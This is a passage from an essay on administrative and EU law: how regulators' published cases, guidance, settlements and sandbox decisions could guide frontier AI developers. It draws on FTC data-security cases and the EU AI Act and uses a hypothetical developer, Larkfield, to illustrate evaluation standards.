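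A court can also disagree with the agency about what the law means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. In *To Restore Separation of Powers, Agency Guidance Must be Reined In*, Schube (2026) treats the decision as further support for the view that guidance lacks the force of law.

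But *Loper Bright* changed less for guidance than for rules, because most guidance hadn't qualified for *Chevron* deference since 2001. Courts can still weigh guidance by how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is, as they have since *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). A published case with facts and reasons should therefore carry more weight than a one-line answer in an FAQ. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may also leave an agency some discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". None of this helps a firm that is too nervous to sue, and Schube concedes that guidance can still frighten people into obeying.

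These decisions concern federal agencies, but the American laws written for frontier AI come from the states. California forbids its agencies to enforce a general guideline that amounts to a regulation unless they have formally adopted it as one. But in *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the state's supreme court held that interpretations an agency reaches while deciding a specific case aren't regulations. An agency may even collect its past decisions in a manual, as long as it summarises them without commentary. A Californian regulator would therefore take less legal risk by publishing what it decided about Larkfield than by adding a sentence about what developers should do.

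The Court of Justice of the EU has dealt with soft law (non-binding instruments such as recommendations) in three main cases, including *Grimaldi* (1989) and *Belgium v Commission* (2018). *Grimaldi* concerned a worker in Belgium who relied on Commission recommendations about occupational diseases. The Court held that recommendations don't give people enforceable rights, but national courts must take them into consideration. In *Belgium v Commission*, Belgium tried to have a recommendation on online gambling annulled. It failed because EU courts won't hear a direct challenge to a recommendation unless the document is really meant to bind despite its name.

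*FBF v ACPR* (2021) allowed an indirect challenge to non-binding guidelines. French banks objected to the European Banking Authority's guidelines on retail products, which the French regulator had announced it would follow. The Court confirmed that the banks couldn't challenge the guidelines directly, but it reviewed them because a French court had asked whether they were valid. It then upheld them.

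That route may not help AI developers much. The AI Office supervises them directly, so there will often be no national measure to challenge in a national court. A developer that disagreed with a digest would probably have to ignore it, wait for a fine, and then ask the EU courts to cancel it. EU judges also care more about whether a document was meant to bind than about whether firms feel they must obey it. Developers are therefore most likely to feel bound by guidance in Europe, and will find it hardest to challenge there.

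### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is a disclaimer. Schube supports a bill pending in Congress, the Guidance Clarity Act, that would put one on every guidance document. It would do little harm, but the EPA's disclaimer didn't persuade Randolph, and one won't reassure a bank that fears its examiner either. Officials can also lose track of the difference between guidance and binding rules. In November 2026, two federal departments announced that seven civil rights guidance documents "are no longer enforceable" (Walsh, 2026, *What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean*), though guidance isn't supposed to be enforceable.

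President Donald Trump set stricter limits in two 2019 orders, which Crowell & Moring's *Federal Guidance* summarises. Agencies had to list their guidance on public websites and take comments on significant documents, and they generally couldn't use guidance to impose new standards of conduct. President Joe Biden revoked both orders in 2021. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026) reports that there were almost 110,000 federal guidance documents by summer 2022, up 46% from autumn 2020. Some of that growth may only reflect better counting, because the websites revealed many previously unlisted documents.

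Five months into his second term, Trump had not restored the 2019 website requirement, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump executive order establishing a portal for regulatory dark matter* (2025). Campaigners were still calling for limits on guidance in 2026, so the old orders apparently are still not in force. A newer one, Executive Order 14192, requires agencies to repeal ten regulations for each one they issue, and counts guidance as regulation. In October 2025, the White House told agencies to try harder to meet this requirement (Bogardus, 2025, *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda*). The order gives federal agencies a reason to publish less AI guidance, but no one gains a say in what they do publish.

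#### A right to propose another method

ACUS based its Recommendation 2017-5 on Parrillo's study. The recommendation urges agencies to give people a fair opportunity to argue for a lawful approach other than the one in a policy statement. It also suggests ways to ensure people can use that opportunity in practice, such as training staff, letting someone other than the direct superior of the official who made the decision hear an appeal, and accepting proposals through intermediaries such as trade associations.

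The developer that wants to make ten attempts and estimate the rest can't tell from ten failures whether its model solves a task rarely or never. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all ten about 60% of the time. The developer's engineers therefore have to infer the difference from the pattern across many tasks, and the AI Office would need to check that inference against real results. If each check took one evaluator four weeks, and five developers each proposed two alternatives a year, the checks would take up less than 3% of a 36-person unit's time. Parrillo found that the staff time needed to consider alternatives makes agencies inflexible mainly when they handle many decisions with few staff, so frontier AI should be one of the easier fields for this remedy.

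Parrillo also recommends that an agency give written reasons for each exception and offer the same exception to every firm in the same position. Other developers could then use the cheaper method too, and the AI Office could answer accusations of favouritism. In effect, each accepted alternative would become another published case.

The AI Act already contains a version of this right. A developer of a model with systemic risk that doesn't follow the code of practice or a European standard can show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The burden of proof is on the developer, which seems fair, as it has the data. The developer may still hesitate to annoy the AI Office, which could investigate it. It could ask anonymously through a trade association, but there are so few frontier developers that the AI Office might guess who was asking.

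#### Comment after publication

The regulator could also publish a case immediately, take comments for 60 days, then answer them and revise the lesson if necessary. Asimow (1985), in *Nonlegislative Rulemaking and Regulatory Reform*, warned that making agencies take comments before they issue guidance would discourage them from issuing it. Taking comments afterwards avoids most of that problem because it doesn't delay the lesson.

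Taking comments on guidance won't stop firms from obeying it too early. A trade association official told Parrillo that companies seeking FDA approval almost always follow draft guidance, even while the FDA is still taking comments on it. A regulator that has just fined a company €20 million under a standard will also be reluctant to admit that the standard is wrong. Admitting this would be easier if the regulator took comments only on the general lesson in the digest and left the decision against Larkfield alone. A critic could then persuade it, without reopening the fine, that adding attempts is the wrong advice for other kinds of test.

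Letting people comment on guidance after publication does more for the public than a right to propose another method, because only developers are likely to use that right, and mostly to save money. A security researcher could point out that fifty attempts will often miss a task the model completes 1% of the time, and a hospital association could describe the harm a successful attack would do. Parrillo thinks agencies have the most reason to consult when guidance relaxes the demands on firms. An AI regulator should therefore look hardest for outside critics when it closes a case without a fine or declares a test good enough, because no developer will object to either.

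## Settlements as precedent and the problem of fair warning

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been publishing cases and inviting comments on them since the late 1990s. It polices privacy and data security under Section 5 of its governing statute, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and doesn't mention computers. The agency has worked out how those words apply to computers mostly by accusing one company at a time, settling, and posting the documents on its website. It had little choice, because Congress made the agency's general rulemaking procedure so burdensome that by 2010 the FTC hadn't used it for 32 years.

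In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Solove and Hartzog argued that these settlements had become the functional equivalent of common law, which judges build up from case to case. Of the 154 complaints they reviewed, all but six came with a settlement agreement. Only one of the FTC's privacy cases had produced a court opinion. Most consent orders give too little reasoning to count as published cases, so the FTC's record tests how far a regulator can get without giving much reasoning.

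### How the FTC makes a settlement

FTC staff investigate in private. If they find a problem, they draft a complaint and an order, and the commissioners vote on whether they have "reason to believe" the company broke the law and whether a case would serve the public. The company can then contest the complaint or sign the order. If it signs, it normally admits nothing and gives up its right to go to court. The FTC publishes the proposed order, takes comments for 30 days, and decides whether to make it final.

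Outsiders can usually read four documents about a settlement: a complaint that alleges the facts, the agreement and its order, a plainer summary for commenters, and a press release. None contains much legal analysis, according to *Indictments Do Not a Common Law Make* (Szoka, 2014).

The order works like a contract between the FTC and the company. It typically bans the conduct described in the complaint, and may require a security programme that outside assessors check. Of the 154 orders that Solove and Hartzog analysed, 86 had parts that lasted 20 years. The FTC can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but breaking an order could cost up to $16,000 per violation at the time. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking one. No other company has to obey the order, and the FTC doesn't strictly have to follow it in the next case.

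### The case for treating settlements as common law

Solove and Hartzog start their argument from how lawyers behave. Chris Wolf, who directed the privacy practice at a large law firm, told them he read every new order as soon as it came out and cited old ones when advising clients. Toby Levin, a former FTC attorney, said the agency writes its orders for "every similarly situated company". If those companies don't react, it may send them warning letters or bring more cases. Levin added that internal memos cited earlier complaints and orders as precedent for new ones. Many states have their own versions of Section 5, and their courts often look to the FTC's interpretations.

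The same faults also recur from case to case. One is vulnerability to SQL injection attacks, in which someone types database commands into a website form, and a badly built site runs them and may reveal its customers' records. In its 2003 complaint against the clothing company Guess?, the FTC pointed out that experts had warned of such attacks since at least 1997 and that simple defences were publicly available. It described the same type of weakness in complaints against Petco in 2005, CardSystems in 2006, ValueClick in 2008 and RockYou in 2012. By 2012, no company that followed the FTC's cases could have expected the agency to excuse it.

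The legal basis for these cases grew broader too. The FTC at first accused companies of breaking their own promises about security. In 2005 it accused the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club of unfairness for having poor security, without relying on any promise. Other requirements became more exact. In 1999 the FTC defined a "clear and conspicuous" notice as one that an ordinary consumer could notice, read and understand. A 2011 order against an advertising company set separate requirements for text, audio and video, specified the wording of a link, and required that opting out take no more than one click.

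Solove and Hartzog make a good case that specialists read the settlements and that vague standards became specific. They have less evidence that companies improved their security as a result. Their main informants were former FTC officials and lawyers who advise companies about the FTC, all of whom have some reason to think the orders matter. Solove and Hartzog also had to compile their list of bad security practices from dozens of separate complaints, which a small company with no privacy lawyer was unlikely to do. In 2015 the FTC itself published *Start with Security*, a short guide with ten lessons drawn from more than 50 cases.

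### Why critics reject the comparison

A company may settle because fighting would cost more than giving in, whether or not it broke the law. The hotel group Wyndham spent $5 million on lawyers before the FTC sued it, according to a supporting brief that Szoka cites. If the FTC brings the case inside the agency, the company argues first before an administrative law judge and then before the commissioners, who voted to accuse it. *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (Sperry, 2020) quotes a former commissioner, Joshua Wright, as saying that the commissioners sided with their own staff in every one of those appeals over nearly twenty years. Most companies pay nothing when they settle and don't have to admit anything.

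Vladeck, the former FTC official, told Solove and Hartzog that staff wouldn't bring a case if the company could plausibly argue that its security was reasonable. That could explain the settlements equally well, since companies with no defence also settle. But it makes the settlements less useful to everyone else, because if the FTC accuses only companies whose security is far below the legal standard, its cases don't show where the standard is.

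When a company settles, no judge tests the FTC's theory. Szoka compares the complaints to indictments, because the commissioners need only think that a case might succeed, and no court can review that decision. Solove and Hartzog point out that the public can comment on each order, that commissioners sometimes publish dissents, and that the FTC has rarely contradicted itself. These practices make the agency more careful and consistent, but they don't replace an independent judge who hears the company's evidence.

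Once companies began going to court, the FTC's record was mixed. In 2017 a judge dismissed its unfairness claim against D-Link, which makes internet routers, because the agency hadn't alleged that any consumer had actually been harmed. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* uses that case to argue that the rules should develop more through court rulings and less through consent orders.

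The most damaging criticism is that settlements don't tell companies what would have been enough to comply. In a real common law system, defendants sometimes win and the judge explains why, so others learn what is safe and what isn't. In work that Sperry quotes, Sperry and Geoffrey Manne call the FTC's process "entirely devoid of analysis of which facts do not lead to liability". Both had supported LabMD, a company fighting the FTC, but the description is fair. The law professor Gus Hurwitz has also argued that the process lacks essential features of common law. In 2014 Wright and Jan Rybnicek, then an FTC adviser, made a similar argument about the agency's competition cases. They wrote that a century of case-by-case enforcement had left businesses unable to tell lawful conduct from unlawful, and that the FTC should issue formal guidelines.

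Solove and Hartzog answer that "reasonable" is a familiar legal standard, which courts in negligence cases define by looking at what careful people in the same business do. A company that follows accepted security practice probably has little to fear. This answer works reasonably well for data security, where official standards bodies had already published detailed advice. It is less reassuring for frontier AI, where developers haven't agreed on how to run many of the tests.

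The best evidence of what the FTC considers enough comes from cases it investigates and then drops. It usually does this without telling the public, but it has occasionally published its reasons. In 2015 it closed an inquiry into Morgan Stanley, where an employee had taken client data. Its letter explained that the bank had sound policies, that one control had failed for a narrow set of reports, and that the bank had fixed it promptly. In 2017 the FTC drew on closed investigations for *Stick with Security*, a series of blog posts. It could publish far more of these explanations without new powers. The European Commission has less excuse for not publishing its reasons, because it already has to write a decision in such cases.

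### *FTC v. Wyndham*

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 hotels and linked their computers to its own network. Hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009. They obtained the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the company that made the software.

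The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, and the company refused to settle. Wyndham argued that the agency had never told companies which security measures Section 5 required, so punishing it would violate fair notice, the principle that the government may not punish a party under a standard it had no reasonable way of knowing. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015).

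The judges explained that how much warning a company deserves depends on who interprets the law. If a court defers to an agency's interpretation, the company must have been able to know that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty", because an agency can choose a stricter reading than a court would. If the court interprets the statute itself, the company needs much less warning. Wyndham had insisted seven times, by the court's count, that the FTC had issued nothing on cybersecurity that deserved deference. The court accepted this and concluded that Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant.

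Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The court admitted that some cases would be close under this test, but Wyndham's wasn't. According to the FTC, the company didn't use any firewall at critical points in its network. After the second break-in, if not before, it should have realised that a court might find its security inadequate.

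The court also considered whether the FTC's earlier settlements had given Wyndham any warning. Wyndham objected that no judge had ruled on the complaints. The court replied that they still help a company to see that its own practices might be unlawful. It compared the allegations against Wyndham with those in the 2006 complaint against CardSystems, which the FTC had issued 19 months before the first attack:

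| CardSystems, 2006 | Wyndham, 2012 |
|---|---|
| Kept personal information in a vulnerable format for up to 30 days | Let hotels store card details in readable text |
| Failed to use strong passwords | Let a hotel keep a default password for remote access |
| Didn't use readily available measures to limit access between its computers and the internet | Didn't use firewalls between the hotels, its own network and the internet |
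| Did too little to detect unauthorised access | Did too little to detect or prevent unauthorised access |

The Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham, however, that the consent orders were "of little use" for understanding what Section 5 requires, because the companies admit no liability and the orders focus on what each must do in the future. So a company can get fair warning from an account of what another firm did wrong, but probably not from a list of remedies. A regulator that wants other companies to learn from its settlements should put most of its effort into the complaint.

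The regulator should also tell companies to read its published guidance. At the hearing in FTC v. Wyndham, the judges asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to look to complaints and consent orders for guidance, and its lawyer couldn't give an example. The court acknowledged it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have studied these documents. But this didn't help Wyndham, because it hadn't claimed to be unaware of them.

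The court ruled before any trial and took the FTC's allegations as true. Wyndham settled that December, so no judge decided whether its security had been unlawful. The ruling may matter more since *Loper Bright*, after which judges no longer defer to a regulator's reading of a statute. On the Third Circuit's reasoning, companies may therefore have lost the right to a precise warning of that reading.

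### *LabMD v. FTC*

LabMD, a laboratory that tested for cancer, fought the FTC for five years. Around 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music, on the LabMD billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to get the file.

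According to the Mercatus Center, the agency's own judge, Michael Chappell, asked the FTC's lawyer where the fairness was in a standard "being issued or published after the case is brought". He dismissed the complaint because the FTC hadn't proved that LabMD's security had harmed anyone or was likely to. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD, which had already stopped operating, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

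The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) threw out the FTC's order. The court assumed that LabMD had broken the law and asked whether the order was enforceable. It imagined the FTC telling a judge that LabMD's security programme lacked some measure, "x". The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes x, and LabMD's expert would disagree. The judge could not tell from the order who was right. If the judge made LabMD add x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, and the judge would end up managing the company's security. A company that faces penalties of up to $41,484 a day must be able to tell what is required of it. The court suggested that a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs could have been enforceable.

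The same problem would arise if a regulator ordered Larkfield to "test its models reasonably" for hacking ability. Larkfield might think ten attempts per task were reasonable, while the regulator might want fifty. If the order instead told Larkfield to keep adding attempts until the score stopped rising, a judge could check whether Larkfield had complied, and its rivals could copy the method.

The FTC had put similar wording in its settlements since the early 2000s. Companies kept signing them, so for well over a decade no court had a reason to ask whether the wording was enforceable. This supports the critics, because it shows that an agency can repeat a mistake across settlements when nobody has a reason to challenge it. The ruling also improved the orders. Sperry quotes an FTC official describing seven orders from 2019 that required specific measures, such as yearly staff training, encryption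 and systems for detecting break-ins.

Sperry thinks the change was overdue but too small. The new orders introduce their lists with the words "at a minimum", so a company could do everything on the list, suffer a breach, and still be accused of unreasonable security. Other companies can use such an order to learn what they shouldn't leave out, but they can't tell when they have done enough.

### Who pays for a new norm

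When an agency announces a norm in a case, it first applies the norm to a company that has already acted. *Chenery* allows this, but the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, once tried to avoid the unfairness. In a 1966 case about Excelsior Underwear, the Board decided that employers must give unions the names and addresses of workers who could vote. It excused the employers in that case and applied the requirement only to elections called at least 30 days later. Another employer, Wyman-Gordon, later refused to hand over its list, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court.

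In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969), six of the nine justices thought the Board had in effect made a rule without following the procedure for one. Wyman-Gordon still had to provide the list of employees' names and addresses, because the Board had ordered it to do so in the company's own case. An American regulator therefore can't safely use one company's case just to announce a requirement for everyone else, but it can apply a new standard to that company and choose a mild remedy.

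In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), the Board had decided that buyers in a company's purchasing department could form a union, although its earlier decisions pointed the other way. A lower court held that the Board had to make a rule before it could change its policy. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because buyers' duties vary so much between companies that a general standard might be of little use. But it suggested that the answer might be different if an agency imposed new liability on people who had relied in good faith on its earlier statements, and it noted that the case involved no fines or damages.

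In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks a civil penalty. The SEC had used an in-house process to fine the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000. After *Jarkesy*, an American agency can still develop a standard through its own orders, but it may have to go to court to fine someone for breaking it, at least where the claim resembles one that courts have traditionally heard. The decision changed less for the FTC than for the SEC because the FTC already had to go to court for civil penalties.

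The FTC's lack of power to fine first offenders makes new norms fairer, though it is usually seen as a weakness. The first company gets an order to change, and only companies that have had a warning risk a penalty. As the Eleventh Circuit explains, the statute also lets the FTC seek penalties from a company that wasn't part of a case if that company knew the agency had already ruled the practice unlawful. The company may argue in court that the earlier ruling was wrong.

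This power doesn't apply to consent orders, so an agency that nearly always settles can seldom use it. It also requires actual knowledge, which gives companies a reason not to read the FTC's decisions. The agency has responded by mailing companies notices of its past rulings. In October 2021 it sent more than 700 companies a notice about fake reviews and misleading endorsements that listed practices it had ruled unlawful in earlier cases.

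An AI regulator could adopt the same sequence by choice. The European Commission can fine a developer in the first case of its kind, and *Jarkesy* doesn't apply to it. In the invented decision, its €20 million fine would be defensible because other developers had already published better methods that Larkfield could have used. If nobody had known that three attempts were too few, the Commission would do better to order new tests, publish its reasons, and save fines for developers that ignored them. Developers might then take less care before the first case, since it wouldn't lead to a fine. The Commission could limit that risk by still fining developers for conduct that any competent developer would have recognised as careless.

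### The FTC's AI orders

The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid is detailed enough for other companies to follow. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed or searched innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The complaint alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it, had fed it poor-quality photos, and hadn't tracked how often it was wrong.

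The order banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. If the company later uses a similar system, it must test the system before deployment and at least once a year afterwards, and check whether errors disproportionately affect people of a particular race, sex or age. It must also train staff, tell customers about the system, investigate their complaints, and shut the system down if the company can't control the risks. Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner, presented these requirements as a baseline for other companies.

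Another retailer could easily turn the order into a checklist, and the complaint links most of the requirements to something that went wrong. But the retailer wouldn't know how many false matches are too many, because the order sets no acceptable error rate. It would also be relying on allegations that Rite Aid disputed when it settled and that no judge had tested.

The AI orders of 2025 mostly add a simpler lesson, that companies need evidence for their claims. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was only 53% accurate on general text in independent tests. The order forbids such claims unless Workado has reliable evidence for them. The FTC also made accessiBe pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities. These orders give engineers less to copy than Rite Aid's does.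 In December 2025, the FTC also set aside its earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr.

The same principle could apply to safety claims by frontier developers. The FTC subpoenaed two of these developers in 2026. If Larkfield told customers that its model posed a low hacking risk, but didn't mention that the model got only three attempts at each test task, the FTC could argue that the claim was misleading. Other developers would learn to describe their tests more carefully, but they might not run better tests.

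Companies might also learn to say less. The Mercatus Center describes the FTC's case against Nomi Technologies, which tracked shoppers and offered them an opt-out that didn't work in physical stores. The law hadn't required Nomi to offer one, and critics concluded that a company was safer promising nothing. California's disclosure rules stop large frontier developers from staying completely silent. But a developer worried about deception claims could keep its published safety documents vague, which would leave other developers less to learn from.

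## Keeping decisions consistent

Suppose the regulator fines Larkfield for allowing three attempts per task but sends a friendly letter to a rival that ran the same test. Another developer that reads about both cases can't tell how many attempts the regulator expects, however well the regulator explained each decision.

Decisions could conflict because two officials at the same authority judged the same test differently, because two authorities read the same law differently, or because a new administration abandoned the last one's position. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A handbook that all staff must follow can stop officials from contradicting each other, but new leadership can rewrite it after a change of government.

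### Officials at the same authority

American asylum decisions show how differently officials can apply the same law. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by the law professors Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, analysed about 400,000 decisions from every level of the asylum system, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. It compared officials in the same office who handled applicants from the same country. Offices assigned cases more or less at random, so each official should have received a similar mix of strong and weak claims.

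In Miami's immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning asylum from one judge and an 88% chance from another. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%.

Those are extreme pairs, and most officials were closer together. Asylum cases often depend on whether an official believes one person's story, whereas an AI regulator can look at test records. AI evaluators will probably agree on how many attempts a developer made, but they could still disagree about whether that was enough, because the AI Act only requires testing in line with the state of the art.

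An AI regulator decides too few cases for anyone to measure its consistency in the same way. If each evaluator judged two tests, and half of all tests were inadequate, one evaluator in four would fail both simply because of which tests they were given. The regulator could instead give several evaluators the same file and ask each to judge it separately. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe such an exercise at an insurance company in *Noise* (2021). Executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The AI Office could run the exercise in a week with Larkfield's test records and half a dozen staff.

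#### Binding the staff

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and stronger appeals. Many agencies also issue guidance that their staff must follow. Nabavi-Noori (2022), in *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, studied this practice at OSHA, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (which handles job discrimination), and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services. The study draws on staff manuals, court filings, and interviews with officials and industry lawyers. Officials at all three agencies thought guidance had to be able to bind frontline staff, because otherwise staff would treat similar cases differently.

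In the United States, an agency that orders its inspectors to follow its guidance risks having a court strike the guidance down. Under the usual test, guidance must leave "the agency and its decision-makers free to exercise discretion". Some judges apply this test even to the most junior officials, while others accept such an order as long as someone more senior can still depart from the guidance. The U.S. Supreme Court heard a dispute of this kind in 2016, over a plan to defer the deportation of some immigrants, but split 4–4 without settling the question.

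Answering one of the two objections to published cases can therefore strengthen the other. Consistency requires norms that officials must follow, but an agency that imposes such norms without public comment may be accused of making law without authority. If every evaluator must insist that developers add attempts until the score stops rising, a developer with a cheaper method can't persuade any of them to accept it. The instruction is addressed only to staff, but in effect it binds the developer too.

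Nabavi-Noori proposes that courts look at the effects on staff and on firms separately. A judge would ask four things:

- whether the agency could have taken the same action without the guidance
- how much indirect pressure the agency can put on firms
- whether the agency has a procedure for contesting the guidance
- whether the guidance is aimed at staff or at the public

The Larkfield digest would do well on the first criterion, since a regulator can find a test inadequate without having published anything, but badly on the last, because the regulator wrote the digest for developers. The regulator could move the instruction into a staff manual, but developers would read that just as closely. The proposal would stop courts from striking down ordinary management, but it wouldn't give developers much more freedom.

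The procedure for contesting guidance matters most to them. The FDA's regulations already contain a version of it, which lets employees depart from guidance only if they can justify it and a supervisor agrees. This keeps junior officials consistent without making the norm permanent. But Parrillo found that busy supervisors seldom agree. An AI regulator with a few dozen evaluators overseeing a handful of developers could name one senior official to decide such requests within, say, a month, and publish the reasons.

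### Authorities that share a law

Under the EU AI Act, officials in 27 countries will advise firms on what the law means. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that officials may interpret it differently from one national sandbox to another. For example, Spain's authority might tell one maker of a hiring tool to test it on applicants of every age, while Finland's might let another test its tool on existing staff. A third maker that read both exit reports would get contradictory advice. If the first two firms kept their exit reports confidential, the two authorities might never find out that they disagreed.

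Ahern also expects "sandbox arbitrage", where firms apply wherever they think they will get the easiest treatment. A sandbox with a reputation for being friendly to technology, or one whose staff understand less than the firms do, could attract more than its share of applicants. The rules don't require a firm to use the sandbox in its own country.

This is still a prediction. Ahern points out that a sandbox can't relax the law for most participants or certify that a product complies, and that large firms may prefer to pay for their own advice and testing. If a sandbox offers firms so little, few will bother to compare 27 of them. But participation protects a firm from fines under the Act if it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, and authorities elsewhere must give weight to the firm's exit report.

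One of the EU's safeguards may even encourage firms to shop for a lenient sandbox. Article 58 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to ensure that taking part in a sandbox "carries the same legal effects across the Union". This saves firms from repeating the process in each country, but it also means that a report from the most lenient sandbox counts everywhere. Mutual recognition is therefore only safe if the sandboxes apply similar standards.

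#### The state of the sandboxes

Most countries had little to compare when Ahern surveyed their preparations in June 2025, because only Spain had a sandbox running. It had received 44 applications and accepted 12 projects, including tools for credit scoring, facial recognition and matching job candidates to vacancies. Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were actively preparing sandboxes, and Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had declared firm intentions. Another 16 had published no detailed plans. Greece doesn't appear in any of the categories.

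Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, still used that count in April 2026, so it is unclear how many sandboxes are running now. The omnibus amendments of July 2026 moved the deadline to August 2027. The delay helps with consistency because most countries can now read the Commission's common rules before they open their sandboxes. Those rules came out in November 2026, three months after the original deadline.

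#### Who can settle a disagreement

The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) require national authorities to cooperate through the AI Board, which can draw up templates and help them share experience. The November rules require authorities to use the same admission criteria. According to the recitals that Europalov reproduces, authorities should also use the Board's templates and adjust them only where a project strictly needs it. The Board and the Commission are supposed to evaluate the sandboxes together, possibly with help from an independent body.

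Countries can also run a sandbox jointly, which would remove the disagreement between them. Ahern found no sign that any countries planned to do this, and found few successful joint sandboxes in finance, where regulators have used sandboxes for a decade.

In September 2026, the Commission proposed a separate, non-binding recommendation on sandboxes in every industry. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. The member states agreed on the recommendation's common principles on 4 December (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

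| Tool | What it can make consistent | Does it bind national authorities? |
|---|---|---|
| Common sandbox rules | Admission, procedure and the content of exit reports | Yes |
| AI Board | Templates, advice and shared experience | Mostly not |
| Recommendation on sandboxes | General principles for all industries | No |
| Data protection dispute procedure | The outcome of one company's case | Yes, but only in data protection |

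The AI tools mostly make the paperwork uniform. Spain and Finland couldn't use any of them to find out which hiring test was right. The AI Act does have a binding procedure for products. If one country restricts an AI system and another objects in time, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. But overly lenient advice from a sandbox wouldn't trigger this procedure, because it doesn't restrict anything.

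EU data protection law has a stronger tool. A company that operates in several countries deals mainly with a lead authority, the one in the country where it has its main EU base. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland. The lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object with reasons. If the lead authority doesn't accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which consists of the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor. The Board normally decides by a two-thirds majority within one or two months. If it can't, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The lead authority must follow the Board's ruling, which the Board publishes.

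The procedure has changed outcomes. In December 2020, the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data. Other authorities objected, and after the Board ruled in 2021, the fine rose to €225 million. In a later case, the Irish authority didn't want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Board overruled it in 2023, and the authority fined Meta €1.2 billion.

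This takes time, and about eight months passed between the Irish draft decision on WhatsApp and the final one. It also works only because the other authorities get to read the draft. In a version for AI sandboxes, an authority could circulate the legal question and its proposed answer, without the firm's name or data, and give the other authorities four weeks to object. The Board could rule on any remaining dispute. The EU would have to amend the Act to make such rulings binding, but authorities could start exchanging the questions now.

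#### What this means for frontier developers

Frontier developers have less room to choose a favorable regulator, because the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Under the European Union's amendments, the AI Office also has exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Exceptions include regulated products such as medical devices, critical infrastructure, and some systems used by police, border agencies, courts and banks.

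The AI Office is also allowed, but not required, to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for small and medium-sized firms. That sandbox would have no power over the national ones.

Putting one office in charge removes most disagreement between authorities, but it also removes the peer authorities who might object to a lenient decision, as other countries did with Ireland. The amendments preserve a little of that pressure by letting a national authority with good reason to suspect a violation ask the AI Office to look into it. The Office then has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't.

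### Changes of administration

The National Labor Relations Board has reversed itself repeatedly while the law stayed the same. In 2000 it decided that graduate students who worked as teaching assistants at private universities were employees and could form a union. It reversed that decision in 2004 and restored it in 2016. The Board has five members on staggered five-year terms, and a new president can usually appoint a majority soon after taking office. By tradition, the Board overrules a precedent only if at least three members agree, but a new majority can easily meet that threshold.

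Under American law, an agency can change its policy if it explains why. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had for years generally tolerated a single swear word on live television. It changed that policy in 2004, and later found that two Fox broadcasts from before the change had been indecent. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing course and give good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that they are better than the reasons for the old one. It must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

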